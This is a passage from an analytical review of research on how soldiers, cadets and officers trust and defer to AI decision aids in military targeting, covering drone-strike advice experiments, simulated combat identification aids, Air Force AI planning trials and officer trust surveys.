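A label identifying the object in a man's hands as a rifle counts as AI decision support, but it doesn't recommend shooting him. In the scenario, armed civilians moved through the area and the order was to fire only on hostile intent, so a cadet could fully believe a "rifle" label and still be right to hold fire until the man took aim. A "camera" label was potentially more decisive because it removed the main reason to think the person was a threat.

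In the drone-strike experiments, the robot's opinion nearly determined whether to fire. An officer who reviews a nominated target is in a similar position, because the nomination already includes a judgment that the target is worth striking. The Australian result therefore provides little evidence about how officers would treat a recommendation to strike.

The labels also did not converse with participants, but this probably explains little of the difference between the studies, since the quiet box in the drone-strike experiments was almost as persuasive as the talking robots.

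The Australian cadets had little need for labels, because each scene gave them about 20 seconds to watch a single approaching stranger. Some complained that the clips were too slow and that the enemy was always obvious. The soldiers in Reiner and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to find their targets, and highlighting helped them. A label might also matter much more to an operator searching a crowded street, where the software can determine which person the operator looks at first.

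Cadets saw the labels from the start of each clip, so they had no earlier answer to defend. In this respect the study was closer to real targeting than the experiments that asked for a first and second answer. Having no earlier answer should have made it easier for cadets to defer to the labels, which makes their lack of deference more informative.

### Confidence, warnings and visible mistakes

After each clip, cadets said whether they felt they had made the right decision. They overwhelmingly said yes, even when they had been wrong or the label was incorrect. In the team's journal article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information because they have relied on their senses all their lives.

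Dobos and colleagues had also told cadets before the experiment that labels could be wrong, and they acknowledge that this may have led some to ignore the labels. Many cadets reported that after noticing one mistake, they stopped trusting the labels in later clips. They could check each label against what they saw on the screen, so a wrong label on an obvious gun would immediately show that the software was unreliable. In the drone-strike experiments, by contrast, participants never learned whether the robot had been right.

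Losing trust in these labels was sensible, because they were right only half the time and the cadets were right about three-quarters of the time on their own. By the rule for calibrated reliance, a cadet who knew both figures should have ignored the labels. The exception was the camera, which cadets identified correctly less than half the time, so even a label chosen at random would have been more accurate. The cadets had no way of knowing this, since they were confident and nobody told them whom they had wrongly shot.

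The result therefore does not establish a general aversion to algorithms. If the labels were right 90 per cent of the time, cadets might soon learn to use them, or they might keep trusting their own eyes and shooting the photographer. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose that future experiments use labels that are 80 per cent reliable and show the software's confidence in each one.

What cadets said about the labels' influence doesn't match their choices. With clear footage, they said correct labels had no effect in 51.8 per cent of cases. With blurred footage, they reported a positive effect from 37.7 per cent of correct labels and a negative effect from 45.2 per cent of incorrect ones, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance when visibility is poor. Yet with blurred footage, cadets made slightly more right decisions when the labels were incorrect than when they were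 correct. They may have rated a label as helpful when it confirmed what they already thought and harmful when it contradicted them. A survey alone would have given the impression that the labels were changing decisions.

### Moral choices that no footage can settle

Advice seems to have more influence when people are deciding what ought to be done. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI in one block of trials, with an "aggressive" AI in another and with a "conservative" AI in a third. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials.

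This is evidence that the cadets relied on the AI, but not that they trusted it too much. Reasonable officers can disagree about whether to launch an attack that would kill enemies and might also kill civilians, so there may have been no right answer for the AI to lead the cadets away from. Militaries should worry instead that the designer's choice between a cautious and an aggressive system could change who lives, even if both systems describe the scene accurately.

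Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. An implicit measure, which doesn't ask people directly, showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials than in the others. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked without one. Because this happened even with the conservative AI, an aggressive AI's advice to attack can't fully explain it.

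Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss a related worry called *moral buffering*, in which people defer to a system partly to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong. The cadets' lower reported responsibility fits that account, but it doesn't show that they followed the AI to feel less responsible, because they may have followed it for other reasons and felt less responsible afterwards.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared machine advice with human advice. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (4 million deaths). After the cadets had chosen, their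 assistant recommended minimising total deaths by sacrificing the civilians. The cadets chose again, received the opposite recommendation and chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human changed their choice, or about 48 per cent of each group. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their choice again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the human, though in groups this small the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

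It is hard to know how deeply the advice changed anyone's mind, because no group answered repeatedly without advice. A cadet who hears a recommendation and must immediately answer the same question again may infer that the researchers want a new answer. The second reversal could reflect this demand effect, or it could be a sensible response to hearing a neglected consideration, first the total number of deaths and then the protection of civilians. Either way, an officer who hears only one of the two recommendations might decide differently from one who hears both.

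### Uncertainty as a condition for deference

| Experiment | What participants could check the advice against | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students and online volunteers | A fading memory of a symbol | 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets | The aircraft's wings and tail, compared with a guide | About 19% of disagreements (estimate) |
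| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian cadets | The person and object on the screen | About 1% of disagreements (estimate, range 0 to 8%) |
| Tossell and colleagues, American cadets | Their own moral views | 48% of cadets moved after the first advice |

These results suggest that people defer to the AI when they are unsure and have no better basis for deciding. The drone-strike participants mostly gave up answers they were unsure of, whereas the Australian cadets could watch the person move and felt sure of what they saw. The moral dilemmas also fit this explanation if uncertainty includes not knowing how to weigh lives even when the numbers are clear.

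If this is right, the important factor is how unsure people feel, which can differ greatly from how often they are wrong. The cadets who shot the photographer didn't feel uncertain, although their situation was objectively very uncertain. Confident officers would then be less likely to harm civilians by following a mistaken label, but more likely to harm them by misjudging the scene themselves.

The comparison can't establish this, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were civilians and heard a robot describe its own competence. The Australian participants were military cadets who knew that the labels might be wrong and saw some that were. Any of these differences might explain much of the gap. The percentages also measure somewhat different things, since moving one step on a five-point moral scale is a smaller concession than reversing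 a decision to fire.

Changing the visibility within a single experiment is a better test of whether people who feel unsure defer more, but the results so far are weak. Hiding part of the aircraft raised switching only slightly in the nine-country experiment. Blurring the Australian footage reduced accuracy without producing a detectable effect of labels. The blurring did not test the idea, though, because the cadets who saw the blurred clips were more confident than those who saw the clear ones. They were also a different group, and 33 per cent of them had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11 per cent in the first round.

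## Command simulations that vary reliability, time and display

In most of these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. An army would probably not field software that inaccurate, and people may respond quite differently to an aid that is nearly always right. Between 2003 and 2009, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tested military aids in a series of simulations, often varying the aid's accuracy. The aids were crude by current standards, but users still had to decide when to check them.

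### Learning how accurate an aid is

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. At first the students assumed the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

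This overreaction makes sense given what a user can see. Suppose a student is right on 80 per cent of slides and an aid is right on 90 per cent, with independent errors. In 100 slides, the aid will be wrong on 8 that she gets right, and those mistakes will look obvious to her. It will also be right on 18 that she gets wrong, but unless somebody tells her the answers, she will probably count some of those as the aid's mistakes too.

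A similar loss of trust turned up two decades later among the Australian cadets, although their labels deserved it.

A Canadian project suggests that telling people an aid's accuracy works better than leaving them to find it out. It used a simulated version of a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to the person in the soldier's sights. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers the signal. If there is no answer, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the experiments, including one that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published the same year.

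The researchers measured reliance by comparing how readily participants fired with how readily they should have fired given the device's accuracy. For example, if four in five figures that don't answer the device are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier should fire at a silent figure unless what she sees favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If shooting a friend is four times as bad, that offsets the 4 to 1 odds of an enemy, and she should go only by what she sees. She relies on the device too much if she fires at every silent figure, and too little if she ignores the silence.

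Participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability, but their trust and reliance became appropriate once the researchers told them the true figure. A second experiment changed how users activated the device and what form its feedback took, which altered how much they trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it. A simulated aid that looks different from the real one may therefore produce misleading trust ratings, even if people rely on it as they would on the real one. Bryant's account of these experiments does not identify the participants, so we can't tell from it whether soldiers judge reliability better than other people.

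### Why rare errors get through

In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets with automation that was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. In the 80 per cent condition, automation failures harmed performance more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information, while in the 60 per cent condition they harmed performance in both cases.

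Complacency should be worst at accuracies far above even 80 per cent. An officer with a new system may check every recommendation at first. Each check takes time, and nearly all of them confirm that the software was right, so he begins to check fewer. He then sees fewer of its mistakes, because an unchecked error looks just like a correct recommendation. His trust keeps growing even as he gathers less evidence for it. This would explain why Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation.

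The officer may also work with the software for a long time before seeing it make a mistake. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of officers will find no errors in their first 100 recommendations, even if they check them all. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent will find none in their first 20.

The table shows what this could mean for 1,000 recommendations. The catch rates are invented.

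| Software's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share the officer catches | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Drops from 99% to 80% unnoticed | 200 | 10% | 180 |

In 1,000 recommendations, an officer who hardly checks the better software approves 9 mistakes, while a vigilant officer with the worse software approves 20. The vigilant officer would have to catch 95 per cent of the worse software's errors to match the better software with no human check. So accurate software is not more dangerous overall, provided that it stays accurate. But the officer who hardly checks it stops only one mistake, so a military that counts on that officer as a safeguard is mostly relying on the software.

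The danger is in the last row, where the software's accuracy falls to 80 per cent, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage or the war has moved from desert to city. If the officer keeps checking as little as before, he approves 180 mistakes instead of 9. He will also be slow to notice the change, because he rarely looks closely enough to find an error.

It is understandable for an officer to check the more reliable software less. If each check takes a minute, he needs at least 100 minutes to find each error in the 99-per-cent software, against 5 minutes in the 80-per-cent software. Checking can also do harm. In every 1,000 recommendations from the better software, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones will throw out about 20 valid recommendations to stop at most 10 bad ones. That may still be worth doing if the bad ones would kill civilians, but an officer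 whose superiors count missed targets might not think so.

An adviser that is wrong half the time can't reproduce this complacency. It will be right ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 runs of ten, so almost nobody experiences the long correct run that makes people stop checking. The drone-strike participants also got no feedback, so they had no track record to become complacent about. Those experiments measure how much people initially trust an unfamiliar adviser. After months of using reliable software, people might defer to it much more, or they might become skilled at spotting its particular mistakes.

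Researchers have a practical reason to use bad advisers, because rare errors take many participants to study. If advice were 99 per cent accurate and each participant completed 12 trials, 89 per cent of participants would never see a wrong recommendation, and collecting 100 wrong recommendations would take more than 800 people. Researchers could instead give each participant a long run of correct advice followed by one planned failure, but each person would then supply only one useful observation. With 64 participants, the estimated share who miss the failure could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

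*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a thesis on finding and identifying targets, reports that the reliability an aid needs in order to help varies substantially with the task and the outcome measured. Features of the automation also affected people's performance more than their ratings of trust and workload, so people may not realise when an aid is making them perform worse.

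### Choosing a missile in a hurry

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If an enemy air-defence launcher switched on its radar, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to send at it.

Around 2004, Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend the missile. They trained University of Virginia undergraduates for about an hour and a half and excluded six who did badly in a quiz, which left 64. Each student made two choices from a printed table of missiles and targets while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. In only one trial, circles beside three candidate missiles showed how well each one fitted the target. For half of the students, that trial also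 included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They took about as long in either case, so the conflict between the circles and the intelligence doesn't seem to have made them think for longer.

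Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate it. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder with or without the circles. A fair comparison would be with students who had the same intelligence and no recommendation. The statistical test is also a weakness, because Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which compares two answers from the same person, and each student apparently saw only one recommendation, either right or wrong. Nobody had more than one aided trial, so a long run of good advice can't have caused the errors.

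Cummings and Guerlain responded cautiously, and planned a prototype in which the software would list the missiles capable of reaching the target without ranking them, leaving the choice to the operator. Rovira and colleagues' results later supported this division of labour. Cummings and Guerlain also cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which correct advice improved decisions and wrong advice made them worse than no advice. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid display information rather than suggest actions unless it is perfectly reliable. That standard seems too strict, since an aid that is wrong once in 100 cases could easily do more good than harm.

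The Tomahawk test measured speed, but it did not compare hurried students with unhurried ones. In a separate simulation of Tomahawk strike planning, planners used the automation significantly more often when they had less time, but the way they solved the problem did not change detectably.

Greater reliance under time pressure may be sensible. An officer might be right 85 per cent of the time with a minute to look, but 70 per cent with ten seconds. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, she should overrule it when she has a minute and follow it when she has ten seconds. Her reliance is biased if it increases more than her loss of accuracy warrants. To detect that bias, researchers would need to measure how accurate people are without advice under each time limit.

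The evidence on fatigue and fear is thinner. One experiment gave 22 drone operators a target-identification system of either high or low reliability. Trust in the two systems differed less than the researchers expected, and the results suggested that fatigue affected the operators' responses. In another of the experiments that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the briefing warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at recognising real enemies. They also mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, but this increase was only marginally significant. The reservists were not evaluating a machine's recommendations, but soldiers who expect an attack might also be more likely to accept a false "hostile" label from a machine.

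### Air Force trials of AI planning tools

More recent military trials have tested much more capable software, but they reveal less about the people overseeing it. In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, AI tools generate battle plans. Developers had two weeks to build the tools for DASH 2, in 2025. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. The Air Force said the software was as accurate as humans. It also said that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

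The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out that Major General Robert Claude was more guarded than the press release. He told reporters that people would still have to check that the plans were viable, though he expected later versions to make fewer errors. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes him as saying that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. His example of an error was software that failed to choose the right sensor for the weather. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* contrasts this with an absurd error, such as sending tanks on an air mission. The wrong sensor is harder to catch than the tanks, because an officer has to know the forecast and think to compare it with the plan.

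This is too much output for an officer to check in full. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and an officer who gave each plan one minute would need five hours per problem. In practice, she would probably look at only a few plans that the software had ranked highest. That would be manageable, but the ranking would largely determine her choice, much as the circles did in the Tomahawk test.

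DASH 3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 and included Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the viability of the best machine-made plans at 97 per cent.

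That figure is for the best tool, and choosing the best performer after the event tends to overstate its accuracy. Air Force training also does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may have put the human planners at a disadvantage. More importantly, the published error rates are for plans, and don't show how often officers using the tool rejected bad plans or good ones. If 97 per cent of plans were sound, there would be 30 bad plans in 1,000, compared with 300 at 70 per cent, so officers would get a tenth of the practice at finding them. The Air Force could measure how often officers catch bad plans by recording which ones they approve in the same exercises.

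### Keeping people checking

Displaying an aid's reliability has some of the best experimental support. In the third Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, participants became better at telling friends from enemies when the device's signal visibly degraded as its reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identification than when it showed them separately. Both benefits depend on the displayed reliability being accurate. A figure from peacetime testing could mislead officers once conditions change, much as the "extensively tested" label misled the West Point cadets.

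Explanations have worked less well. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when the aid did not deserve it, perhaps because an error is easier to forgive once someone has explained it. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations of an AI's advice in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, although they saved time and often improved accuracy. Romeo and Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of research on AI. They found it more promising to get people to put effort into verification, and recommend explanations that prompt users to check for themselves. Verification takes time, though, and the Air Force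 wants these tools mainly for their speed.

Another proposal is to make officers record their own judgment before they see the advice. This guards against officers never forming a view of their own, but it works well only if their judgment is accurate. Suppose there are two possible answers, errors are independent and the software is right 99 per cent of the time. An officer who is right 70 per cent of the time will disagree with the software on 304 of 1,000 cases, and the software will be wrong in only 7 of them. After a few dozen disagreements in which the software was right, he may well start deferring to it automatically. An officer who is right 95 per cent of the time will disagree with it on only 59 cases, including 9 or 10 of the software's 10 errors.

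The drone-strike participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they usually changed their answers when the AI disagreed. In some experiments of the late 1990s, by contrast, people underused good aids that gave advice only after they had answered.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving advice only on request, which would at least let officers look at the evidence first. But the strike planners asked for more automated help when they were short of time, so this safeguard may weaken when officers have the least time to check the advice. Removing the recommendation, as in the Tomahawk prototype, is more robust, but it also gives up the benefit of good recommendations. That loss is harder to justify when the software outperforms human planners.

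Interface design can undermine any of these measures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and telling experienced users clearly when a design differs from what they are used to.

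Officers who use accurate software rarely see it fail, and training on failures is meant to give them that experience. But in Dzindolet and colleagues' research, students who saw an aid fail went on to distrust reliable ones, so a course that consisted mostly of failures might teach officers to reject good advice as well as bad. Trainees would need to practise on both, and to learn after each case whether they had been right to accept the advice.

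A military could also plant known errors among the real recommendations. If it added 50 errors to 1,000 recommendations from software that is 99 per cent accurate, an officer would meet an error about once in every 18 cases instead of once in 100. It could then measure how many of the planted errors each officer catches. But a planted error could cause a wrong strike if nobody removed it in time. Exercises would therefore be the safest place to do this, though officers may be more alert in them than on an ordinary shift.

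## Surveys of what officers say about trusting AI

Surveys have reached people more senior than those in most of the advice experiments, including officers in the group from which the American military will choose its generals and admirals. Researchers asked them which AI systems they would trust, for what purposes and under whose supervision. But these surveys didn't give officers recommendations to accept or reject, so they can't show how often the officers would follow bad advice.

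### Rating invented systems

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, people rate or choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. An earlier paper on the same survey, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports that nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings. Lushenko calls this a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole. Most officers were between 36 and 55.

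Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army adopts in a large war against a peer adversary. After each one, they rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. The descriptions gave the technology's platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision and autonomy. They also gave the civilian casualties, the friendly soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation in force and another country that used the technology. These features varied independently, so a precise system was no more likely than an imprecise one to be, for example, fully autonomous. Any difference in the average ratings of precise and imprecise systems is therefore due to precision or to chance.

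Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The main effects were:

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest number, compared with 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum, compared with moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International, compared with none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full, compared with shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection, compared with strikes | +0.07 |
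| Contribution to the mission | High, compared with medium | +0.05 |
| Platform, other users | Any | No detectable effect |

The paper describes these as changes in the probability of trust, but the outcome was a rating on a five-point scale, so a change of 0.11 is a little under half a point.

The size of each effect in the table depends on the range Lushenko chose, so the table doesn't show that officers care almost three times as much about casualties as about precision. The highest casualty figure seems to have been 1,000 to 2,000, judging from one officer's comment. The precision levels followed earlier surveys of the public, and in one of those surveys even "moderate" precision meant being right 85 per cent of the time. Officers never rated a system that performed as badly as the robot in the drone-strike experiments.

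The officers' average ratings leaned towards trust, although Lushenko stresses their scepticism and some of their comments support him. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint. Systems with the most civilian casualties averaged 0.47, just below the midpoint.

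### What the officers meant by trust

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers seem to have answered a broader question. They learned how many civilians each system had harmed before they rated it, so a low rating may express disapproval of the harm rather than doubt about the system's reliability. A weapon can perform as expected and still kill many civilians. Regulation also raised trust, although it does not by itself make software more accurate. Lushenko suggests that approval from political authorities may help shield commanders from blame, which would give officers a reason to welcome oversight even if it didn't make the recommendations more believable.

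A survey could separate these meanings. In three experiments with the American public, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) distinguishes trust in a system's reliability from interpersonal trust. It also measures how much people blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians.

The officers wanted some regulation, but their ratings provide little evidence that they cared whether it was international or American. Trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference well within chance. Lushenko's summary emphasises international oversight, which makes the finding sound more specific than it is.

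The officers' preference for human control is clearer. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy, and full autonomy lowered trust further when the purpose was a strike. This is useful evidence about what officers will accept. But a commander might trust targeting software more because an officer checks it, while that officer approves most nominations because the software seems good. The officer's review would then provide less protection than the commander assumes.

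One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. That could refer to two different measures, so an officer who insists on 95 per cent could get a far more dangerous system than they intended. If 95 per cent of the targets labelled hostile are hostile, 1 strike in 20 is a mistake. If instead the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of all vehicles, but only 10 in 100 are hostile, almost a third of its "hostile" labels will be wrong.

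Surveys can also show how officers weigh one kind of error against another, which the advice experiments mostly leave out. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. If sparing an enemy always led to one soldier's death, that standard would justify striking whenever a target was more likely than not to be hostile. Officers in the survey as a whole seemed to set a stricter limit, since their trust fell once civilian deaths exceeded about 20, however much the system contributed to the mission.

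Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenario describes a technology that an army uses in a war, and in his 2024 account of the same survey he calls it trust "on the battlefield". The battlefield reading fits the scenario better and is more useful for questions about targeting. Even so, the officers answered questions about a technology as a whole, not about a particular recommendation to strike.

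Lushenko also checked whether officers answered consistently by showing them the same description before and after the nine main ones. Their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time, so about one in eight changed within a few minutes without any advice. The drone-strike experiments had no such baseline. Lushenko's figure doesn't apply directly to them, because the survey's five-point scale gave people more ways to change an answer than the experiments' choice between enemy and ally.

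### Cadets and officers in other countries

In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. According to Lushenko, the cadets trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

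That combination is a possible warning sign, but it doesn't show that the cadets would follow more bad advice. A cadet might accept an error-prone system because they expect to catch its errors. The two groups also differed in age, rank and experience, so the survey can't show which difference made the cadets more trusting.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Lushenko later summarised the research as showing that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

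In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss what such generational differences mean. Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust and support "minotaur warfare", in which machines supervise human troops in combat. To show that training has this effect, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others, or at least measure the same cadets' attitudes before and after training.

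Sparrow makes a more basic objection to deferring to the young on technology. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders, but they may also have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Henschke adds that whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. Surveys measure only whether people trust it, so no one can tell whether a high rating from cadets is good or bad until someone has tested the software.

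There is less evidence from outside the United States. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that the attitudes of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College depended on largely the same factors as the Americans'. He describes earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental and not specifically about the trust needed to work with machines.

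### Supporting a system without trusting it

People may also accept AI that they do not trust. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George, Lushenko et al., 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 1,008 American adults about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Each respondent read four descriptions with randomly varied features and said whether they supported using AI in that setting and whether they trusted it. Support exceeded trust by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.054 for armed drones. Kreps and colleagues call this gap a trust paradox.

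The gap between support and trust is real but small, at about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. It was also nearly the same for every type of system. On the rescaled scores, it was 0.049 for fully autonomous systems, 0.051 for mixed control and 0.052 for manual control, which the researchers defined as having no machine involvement. If doubts about handing decisions to a machine caused the gap, it should have shrunk when humans made all the decisions. People may just agree more readily that they "support" something than that they "trust" it.

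A person can support a system they distrust without contradicting themselves. They may think that an AI-guided drone makes too many mistakes, but fewer than the alternative. Calibrated reliance involves the same kind of comparison, between the software and the officer's own judgment. Kreps and colleagues consider similar explanations for support despite distrust, including a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, optimism about future versions and a fear of missing out.

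A similar gap appeared among officers. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes another experiment at the two war colleges, also in October 2023. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a baseline group read about AI without these details. Compared with the baseline group, trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. The 10.5 per cent difference was statistically significant in only one of Lushenko's two analyses.

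Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight (minotaur warfare) significantly more than they trusted it. They also supported it more than any of the other three arrangements. This seems to conflict with the conjoint survey, in which full autonomy lowered trust, and with Lushenko's conclusion that officers consistently prefer human control. The results are compatible if officers dislike machine oversight but think an army needs it to act faster than its enemy. In the podcast, Lushenko says senior officers have learned from their own leaders to support technology they do not trust.

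If so, distrust among officers is a weak safeguard. An officer who doubts the software but believes that speed wins battles may approve its nominations as quickly as one who trusts it.

### Approving a strike on a machine's information

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which found algorithm aversion among 2,015 Israeli military personnel, comes closer to measuring behaviour because participants made decisions about simulated strikes. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap.

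Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison he describes is good evidence that participants did not favour machines over people, but weaker evidence against rubber-stamping. If officers approved, for example, 95 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 85 per cent of those based on software, they would be warier of the software but would still approve most of the strikes it proposed. To find out whether participants were catching the software's errors, researchers would need to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and compare approval rates for those and for sound ones.

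The same applies to the finding about more detailed information. Closing the gap in trust between the software and the analysts is an improvement if the software is as reliable as they are. If it is less reliable, officers should trust it less, and detail that leads them to trust both equally does harm.

Approval also depends on how willing a person is to strike at all. According to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary. A vengeful officer might approve a machine's nomination without trusting the machine much.

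### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Lushenko writes that his conjoint results contradict earlier claims that military personnel uncritically defer to machines. The results can't contradict those claims directly, because the survey gave no one an opportunity to defer. An officer can sincerely prefer precise, well-regulated AI and still accept an AI's wrong label when tired. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

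Studies that measured both attitudes and behaviour in the same people suggest that the two are loosely connected. The strongest correlation so far is 0.425, between civilians' questionnaire scores and how often they followed an AI's recommendations. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 per cent of people with above-average trust would also rely on the AI more than average, compared with 50 per cent if trust scores were unrelated to reliance. A military that used such a questionnaire to identify the officers most likely to over-rely on software would be wrong about more than a third of those it picked.

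The military evidence linking what people say about AI to how they act is less direct. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and adjusting for their attitudes to AI explained little of the difference. The Australian cadets reported that labels had influenced them, but their choices showed no such effect. The link may well be weaker still in the conjoint survey, where officers rated imaginary systems.

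Officers' answers match their behavior only loosely, partly because these surveys measure only trust in the machine. Whether an officer follows advice also depends on how far she trusts her own judgment, so surveys that measured both would probably predict officers' behavior better.

Stated trust matters more directly for decisions about adoption. Lushenko points out that senior officers have some latitude over how the military develops new technology, trains people to use it and introduces it, even when their superiors have ordered them to adopt it. Their preferences for human control and high precision could affect which systems reach the officers who approve strikes. He recommends aligning doctrine and policy with these attitudes to encourage more trust, but more trust would be an improvement only where the software has proved reliable enough to justify it.

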